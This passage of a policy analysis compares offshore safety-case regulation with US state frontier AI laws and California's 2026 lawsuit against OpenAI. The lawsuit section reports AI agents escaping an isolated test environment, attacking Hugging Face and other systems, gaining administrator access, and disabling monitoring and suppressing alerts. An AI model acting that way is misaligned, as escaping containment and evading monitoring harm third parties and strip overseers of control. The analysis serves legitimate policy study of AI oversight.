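Comparisons between countries give the regulations limited support. Between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, according to a law review article by Weaver. The National Commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. But the European figure is not for Britain alone, and the comparison does not separate the effect of an accepted safety case from that of better-funded inspectors or compulsory safety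 management. Fatality rates are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, as BP's falling injury figures had shown.

An incident on BP's Forties Alpha platform shows that requiring an accepted safety case does not always prevent dangerous failures. Operating a British platform without one was already an offence in November 2003, when a corroded gas line ruptured and flooded the platform with methane. The wind was strong and the gas did not ignite, so the crew escaped a disaster like Piper Alpha. BP admitted breaking the law by letting the pipes corrode and paid a fine of $290,000. A former engineer on the platform told the Commission that BP had been running the depleted field at minimum cost before selling it.

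After Deepwater Horizon, the Commission recommended that the United States strengthen its detailed rules and add an approach similar to the safety case, tailored to each facility. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation Endorses Wrong Headed British* criticized this as another form of self-regulation. That criticism is too broad for the British system, in which officials sent hundreds of notes demanding answers and could refuse to let a platform operate. It applies much better to the American spill plans, which officials approved without noticing that they listed walruses, animals that don't live in the Gulf of Mexico. The evidence supports making companies analyse their dangers for a critical reader who can refuse approval, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the power to refuse.

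HSE estimated that complying with the British regulations had cost between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of its forecast. It expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, with only £1.1 billion coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from better management preventing ordinary accidents. An AI law aimed solely at catastrophe would lack these steady, visible savings to justify its costs.

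### What an AI regulator would lack

Offshore regulators knew a good deal about how platforms fail. Gas leaks, corroded pipes and blowouts had all happened before, and engineers understood the physical processes behind them. Companies could estimate how often such failures occur from decades of incident records. Even so, some British managers doubted the value of these estimates and questioned how heavily safety cases relied on them.

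An AI regulator would have much less evidence to work with. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are real incidents it can study, but they can't be used to estimate how often a more capable model will evade its controls. A developer could still state a probability of catastrophe, and the number might look as exact as one for a gas leak but be mostly guesswork. The regulator would do better to focus on claims it can examine, as HSE's assessors did when they questioned fire protection and escape routes. For instance, it could ask whether a monitor covers every way of reaching a model, or how the developer would know if the monitor had stopped working.

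The regulator would also need staff who can ask such questions. Oil inspectors can visit a platform and see whether a pipe has corroded, but inspectors checking a model's safeguards would need access to the developer's systems and expertise that the leading AI companies also want to hire. Without enough of these staff, an approval condition for AI would probably resemble the American spill plans more than the British safety case.

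A six-month review also takes up little of the life of a platform that may operate for decades, but it could outlast an AI developer's lead over its rivals. Reviews do not always have to be slow, though. Bromwich told the committee that the average time his agency needed to deem an exploration plan complete was 37 days before the disaster, 83 during the crisis and 34 afterwards. Those figures cover only the first stage of an application, but they suggest that companies and officials can adapt to closer scrutiny once they know what it requires.

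## State frontier AI laws: from a plan before training to a plan published and followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to write a safety plan before training the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which lets developers train and release models at any time as long as they publish a safety plan and follow it. New York and Illinois have since based legislation on SB 53's design.

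### A protocol before the first training run

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some expensive adaptations of those models. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and put in place a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol."

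The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for unreasonable risk, when it would shut everything down, and how it could change the protocol. The developer had to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had met them, which addressed the vagueness that Haar had complained of in city plans. It also had to publish the protocol, with limited redactions, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

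Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the bill prohibited both release and ordinary internal use.

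Unlike the British rules for oil platforms, SB 1047 did not require an official to accept the protocol. The developer would have decided for itself whether it was ready, though a court might later have disagreed, applying a standard that the developer had not written. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully staff had followed it, and whether it was worse than the protocols of companies with comparably powerful models.

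In the hypothetical case, the developer whose model passes test X on 1 March could have rewritten its protocol that evening and, as under SB 53, taken 30 days to publish the material change. The rewrite would not have made the release lawful, though, because the bill's ban on unreasonable risk applied regardless of what the protocol required. The company's engineers would also have had to stop using the model for everyday work until the risk was acceptable.

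From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. This requirement was unusual and useful, because it would have made a company consider how its plan might fail even if everyone followed it.

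The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. He could also have sought penalties, but only where a violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

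### Why Newsom vetoed it

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that its cost thresholds would exempt most smaller startups and that California had to act because Congress had been slow to regulate technology, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). A California State Assembly analysis of the bill opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier companies, who listed losing control of autonomous AI systems among the risks. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but found some parts "concerning or ambiguous".

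OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted Congress to make the rules. The bill did not require companies that publish their model weights to be able to shut down copies outside their control. But these companies worried about their duty of care, which extended to many of the versions that other people might make and that they could hardly predict. On the other hand, a company could not recall weights once it had published them, so it needed to consider misuse beforehand.

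In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

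Newsom's objection to size does little to explain the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts companies with less revenue from most of its duties. His point about where a system is used applies better to a system built to screen job applicants than to a general-purpose model, which one company may sell to a hospital, a bank and a student. The developer cannot know every use in advance, and the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon depends mainly on what the model can do.

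His request for evidence was more reasonable in 2024 than it would be now, after AI agents have broken into the systems of real companies. Even so, a developer about to start training does not know what its model will be able to do, and "reasonable care" would have given it little guidance. An oil company in British waters learns whether its safety case is good enough before it starts production, but under SB 1047 an AI developer might have learned this only when the Attorney General sued. The bill would have imposed some of the burden of an approval system without the certainty of approval.

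After the veto, Wiener wrote that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, as Legal Dive reported.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

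The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the written plan but dropped the requirement to finish it before training, the ban on release at unreasonable risk, the yearly audits and the requirement for objective detail. The legislature declared in its findings that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the bill's duties do little to standardise reporting, because each developer still decides what to say about the ten required topics.

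One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI addresses this in its SB 53 framework by writing that it "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts. It would be hard to prove that a developer with this wording had broken its plan, even if it never consulted anyone.

Publishing the transparency report remains the only condition for release. A developer may include it in the system card, the technical report that companies usually issue with a model. The developer doesn't have to show that the risk is acceptable.

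Nobody in the state government can reject a framework or delay a release. The Attorney General can sue after a breach. SB 53's penalty section provides for a civil penalty but not for an order to withdraw the model, which SB 1047 would have allowed him to seek.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. This made the law easy to pass, but it also meant that the leading companies had to change little at first. The law is useful mostly if one of them later wants to stop following those practices. Anthropic itself argued this in a later post, writing that the law ensures that companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

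### How the state would find out

The people who know whether an AI developer has followed its framework usually work for the developer. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

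These protections may matter more than the published reports, but they cover a fairly narrow group. An engineer outside it must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also do not cover a complaint that the framework is too weak unless the person can point to a breach or a specific danger.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

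When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the known harm was to computer systems. Whether SB 53 required the company to report this would probably depend on whether the agents had used deception in the Act's sense. SB 1047 was broader, covering any behaviour that a model engaged in on its own, other than at a user's request, and that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It gave the developer 72 hours to report. SB 53's narrower definition seems a poor choice for a law meant to warn officials before a catastrophe happens.

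### Thirteen minutes of revenue

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million. A company that just meets the law's revenue threshold for a large frontier developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty.

The leading companies are much larger. The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August. At $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 13 minutes. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, put the figure at nearly $70 billion, which would shorten the time to under eight minutes.

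Comparing the penalty with revenue may understate its effect, because revenue is not profit and a company may fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the penalty. The Act also doesn't say how to count violations. If a developer releases a model six weeks before a promised safeguard is ready, a court might count one violation or 42, one for each day. A $42 million penalty would be noticeable, but OpenAI would take in that much revenue in about nine hours.

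SB 1047's penalties would also have been small for a company like OpenAI. The maximum for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train was $10 million, and OpenAI would take in that much in a little over two hours. The power to seek a court order mattered more, because a judge might have stopped sales altogether.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, described the Californian law as mirroring it. The bills had much in common, but New York's also included the central prohibition of SB 1047, which barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

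Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments removed the release ban and brought the act close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. About fifteen months earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill containing the same release ban.

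New York kept some differences from California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no such group of officials whose regular job is to follow these companies. If the New York office hires people who understand the models, it may notice a weak framework, but it cannot require developers to have their frameworks accepted before they release a model.

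Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general design and restores outside audits, starting in 2028.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Before training | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Who chooses the safeguards | Developer, under a duty of reasonable care | Developer | Developer | Developer |
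| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, though the bill first passed with one | No |
| Required outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | From 2028 |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No | No |

Outsiders cannot see whether a company has kept its promises, but an auditor can check, and audits work best when the plan is precise. If a developer commits to a monitor that covers every way of reaching the model, an auditor can look for gaps, whereas a commitment to "appropriate" monitoring lets the auditor confirm only that some monitoring exists and that someone at the company thought it appropriate. How much Illinois's audits can verify will therefore depend on how developers write their frameworks, and developers will write them knowing they will be audited.

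A company that picks and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, and a lenient auditor will find more clients. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to set rules for audits and allowed fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation by an auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke the requirements.

Two further California bills concern outside verifiers. SB 813 originally proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified companies would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That design would reward companies for being checked rather than penalise them for refusing. It could attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but it makes the certifier's quality more important, because a careless certificate would weaken an injured person's claim as well as misinform the public. AB 1405 would require AI auditors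 to enrol with the state.

The state laws may not remain separate for long. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first release treated as "High" for cyberattack ability. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three tests, which used hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI noted that the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. It could not rule out that the model had reached "High", so it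 applied what it considered the associated safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required protections against misalignment for models at this level, to catch a model that deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before releasing the model.

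OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring those protections only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

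The critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes while it developed better tests.

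OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it published its clarification with the release, when a stricter reading could have delayed the product. A court that took the approach of the Florida judges in *Pinecrest Lakes* would read the plan for itself and give no special weight to the company's interpretation. SB 53 excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers what OpenAI told the public about its compliance but not a failure to follow the framework, so a sincere misreading could still be a violation.

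OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending its framework on 5 February to add the condition about autonomy, releasing the model the same day, and publishing the change with its reasons by 7 March. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by deciding that the model was not "High", since the evidence was uncertain, but it chose the more cautious label. If that label brings legal duties and a lower rating does not, a company's lawyers may start to prefer the lower rating in doubtful cases. A law could reduce this incentive by requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic once set a similar rule for itself.

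The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's July article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), recalled the February dispute but reported no finding or penalty. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that the company could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy. That is a fair question about the July models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, but it does not settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

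### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its plan under the European Union's code of practice. The document is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of these laws.

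The two frameworks define the most dangerous level of cyberattack ability in almost the same words. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework calls this level "Critical" and, in a passage Nolan quotes, commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework calls it Tier 3 and does not require a halt or any particular safeguard.

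Instead, OpenAI makes one general promise in the new document. It will implement "appropriate" mitigations, and if the remaining risk is unacceptable, it will not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk sufficiently. OpenAI decides what is acceptable through "a holistic judgment" that takes account of test results and expert advice. The framework applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to internal use.

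The Midas Project's complaint in February was about what a specific requirement meant. Under the new framework, GPT-5.3-Codex would roughly match Tier 2, whose description resembles OpenAI's definition of "High", but the framework does not require misalignment safeguards for a Tier 2 cyber model. The group would instead have to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable, on a scale that OpenAI controls.

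The new framework does have separate tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory. It also commits the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might undermine that conclusion. The Attorney General could enforce this commitment fairly easily if the company wrote no justification, because he would only have to show that it was missing, but he would find it much harder to prove that a written justification was wrong.

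### Promising less where the promise counts

Anthropic had made the same division before SB 53 took effect, using its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Because its general promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, SB 53 did not prevent the company from withdrawing it in February 2026. Anthropic announced the change openly, so the withdrawal does not strictly contradict its prediction that the law would stop developers from dropping commitments quietly. But the law was also supposed to make the commitments harder to drop.

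Companies have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. SB 53 and the European code cover some subjects that the companies' own policies treat differently or leave out, and each has its own definitions. Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and would meet other legal requirements through separate documents. A company with offices in several countries would probably want a compliance document even if it did not want to weaken its promises.

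Those reasons explain why a second document exists, but not why OpenAI left the halt out of it. Stopping development at the most dangerous level of cyberattack ability is plainly relevant to the catastrophic risks in SB 53, which include cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. The most likely explanation is that lawyers do not like to turn a promise into a legal duty when the statute does not require it. This is an inference from the texts, and two companies are a small sample. OpenAI may also have seen no need to repeat what it had already published elsewhere.

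Still, SB 53 gives developers an incentive to be vague, because it penalises them for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one. A careful company lowers its legal risk by moving precise commitments out of the enforceable document, and the companies with the most precise commitments have the most to move. A stricter penalty would strengthen this incentive.

Legislators could remove part of the incentive to be vague by setting minimum content, so that vagueness would itself be a violation. SB 1047 attempted this by requiring objective detail. Legislators could also treat every safety policy a company publishes as part of its legal framework, but the company might then publish less, and the public could lose documents such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. Some gap between binding and voluntary promises is probably healthy, because a developer should be able to set a goal it may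 miss, such as finding more flaws in its filters than outside experts do, without risking a penalty. There is a stronger case for binding a developer to a promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, because people rely on that promise most when the developer has the strongest reasons to break it.

SB 53 gives the voluntary documents some indirect force, because its ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew that it did not, moving its legal commitments elsewhere would not protect it. The company could still withdraw the promise before breaking it. General law on deceptive statements can be used in a similar way, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

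## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: safety promises under general law

Even where no law requires a company to have safeguards, the state can sue it for deception if it advertises one it does not use. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, relied partly on this principle when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on his allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

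### When a broken promise is deceptive

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says the law is deliberately worded broadly to cover new kinds of deception as well as familiar ones, and that it applies to AI developers. Fraud is easier to prove under this law than in the everyday sense, because the state must show that a statement was likely to mislead the public but doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

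Not every broken promise meets that test. Suppose the developer in the invented case releases its model on 2 March without safeguard Y, while its website still promises that no such model will go out until Y is working. Customers who read the promise will assume that Y is running, so the state has a strong case. If the developer instead announces on 1 March that it has dropped the rule, nobody who reads the announcement is misled about Y. The state would probably have to show that the original promise was misleading when the developer made it, for instance because it never intended to keep it. Otherwise, the developer could comply with deception law without building Y.

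How specific the promise is also matters. An engineer can check the claim "we record every action our agents take" against the logs, but "we take safety seriously" is too general for a court to call false. Much of what AI companies publish about safety falls between the two.

### What the state alleges

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on them escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

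One of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53's publication condition therefore did not yet apply to it. Only a condition on training, testing or internal use could have required OpenAI to prove beforehand that its test environment was secure.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports a further allegation that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for five days in May.

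According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks, and an agent visiting a forbidden website could count as a loss of control just as one breaking into a hospital's network could. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI's containment often failed, but weak evidence of how much harm resulted.

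Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. KPBS reports that he accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this weakens the state's best source of evidence, because SB 53 relies on employees to report breaches that outsiders can't see.

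### The assurances and the evidence against them

The deception claim compares what OpenAI told the public with what the state believes was happening.

| Assurance, as the complaint describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
| Research environments were secure enough to prevent real-world damage | Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face |
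| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |

The evidence on monitoring looks strongest. KPBS reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The escape alone is weaker evidence, because even a well-built test environment can have an undiscovered flaw. The state needs to show that OpenAI's usual practice before July was worse than the company had publicly described.

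California also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. This criticism is weak on its own, because some tests have to run without the usual refusals. A developer cannot measure how well a model can attack a network if the model refuses to try. But a developer that turns off safeguards depends much more on containment and monitoring, and the state alleges that both failed.

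Bonta also cites two reports that OpenAI published in the autumn, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October the company disclosed that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both reports came out after the attack, so they can show that earlier assurances were false only if OpenAI already knew of these problems when it gave those assurances. They are more useful to the state as evidence that the danger continues and a court should act.

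### Where SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework fit

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance statute. Its introduction accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies" but doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, and a caption need not list every statute involved.

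To decide whether OpenAI breached SB 53's duty to comply, a judge would compare the company's conduct with the framework it had designated under the Act. Since May 2026, that framework has applied to internal use only "in some cases". Under the Unfair Competition Law, the judge would look at whatever OpenAI told the public, including in blog posts and the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI may also have made safety promises directly to Bonta. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement he signed in 2025 when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If the summary is accurate, the state secured these commitments while it had leverage, because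 OpenAI needed its approval. However, a duty to review each model is much weaker than a duty to stop if the review goes badly.

### A nuisance claim needs no promise

Deception law protects people who might rely on a false statement, but reliance on OpenAI's assurances did not cause the break-in at Hugging Face. Most victims of an AI accident will never have read the developer's safety policy.

Bonta's second claim, public nuisance, avoids this problem. In California, a public nuisance is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as pollution from a factory. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the social value of testing in that way. If a court agrees, it can order OpenAI to end the danger even if the company never promised anything.

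Deciding how much risk is unreasonable is difficult because neither the nuisance statute nor SB 53 specifies how secure a test environment must be. A judge would have to set a standard after hearing experts disagree. This resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047. Nuisance cases can also outlast many generations of AI models. Californian local governments sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead in people's homes and settled for $305 million in 2019.

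### What a court could order

California is asking for injunctions, the return of any money OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities as defendants and allows for a hundred more to be added.

At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. But judges can also count deceptive statements by how often they reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted many thousands of communications. The penalty in the OpenAI case could therefore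 be very small or very large, depending largely on how the court counts violations.

Recovering profits may be harder. OpenAI was not paid for the attack on Hugging Face, so the state would have to connect some of the company's income to misleading safety claims or careless testing. That connection would be easier to show for a business customer who chose OpenAI because of its promises about monitoring than for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals.

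An injunction would probably matter most, because it could require OpenAI to secure its test environments and monitor its agents from then on. It would in effect be a binding safety plan for one company, and a judge could enforce it through contempt of court, but its terms would need to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt "reasonable" data security because the order was too vague about what the company had to do. An order to monitor AI agents "appropriately" could fail for the same reason.

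### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that, since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

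OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems. This is a fair argument for industry-wide rules, but it does not rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. The repairs since July do not rebut that claim either, though they may persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary.

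Four nonprofit groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November. Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, as the law requires of private plaintiffs. This requirement keeps out people with no real stake in a dispute, but it also makes it hard for private plaintiffs to sue over a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

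### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The National Law Review (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and reports that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight more states filed on 14 October. Those eight cases mainly concern harm to ChatGPT users, such as children and people seeking medical advice. California is trying to apply similar law to something that happened inside a company's research programme.

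The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring such cases nationally. Federal law lets it act against deceptive practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Like nuisance law, the ban on unfair practices applies even if the company made no promises.

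The FTC has long used its powers against unfair and deceptive practices to address careless computer security. In 2012 it sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its network three times, alleging that the company's security was unfairly weak and that its privacy policy misrepresented that security. Wyndham settled in 2015 and accepted regular security audits under a 20-year order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks such an order. A settlement with an AI developer could likewise make the developer's voluntary promises binding.

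On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The inquiry is not an accusation, and the FTC may close it without suing anyone.

### What this route leaves uncovered

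California sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this size but too late to prevent it. A court could act sooner if the state discovered a false assurance before anything went wrong, but the state usually discovers one through an incident. By then, a more capable model might have caused damage that no injunction could repair.

Companies that make definite promises are also the most exposed to deception law. A developer that promises constant monitoring but manages it only 95% of the time has made a false statement, while a more dangerous developer that promises nothing and monitors nothing has not. Nuisance or unfairness claims might apply to the second developer, but the state would have to prove how much monitoring was enough.

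Such cases may lead companies to promise less in public, which they already have reason to do in their SB 53 frameworks. The effect may be limited, because business customers want assurances before they give an AI agent access to their systems. Some retreat would be good if it removed promises that companies were not keeping. It would be worse to lose specific promises that companies mostly keep, because outsiders learn the most from those.

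The case may also discourage developers from disclosing problems with their own systems, because California drew on OpenAI's own reports about its agents. To address a similar problem, American aviation regulators waive penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. An AI law could similarly protect developers who report incidents early and completely, while still penalising those who conceal an incident or lie about their safeguards.

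Finally, someone has to be willing to sue. California had unusual reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a later Attorney General could decide differently under the same law.

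## The European Union: a legal duty with a voluntary code

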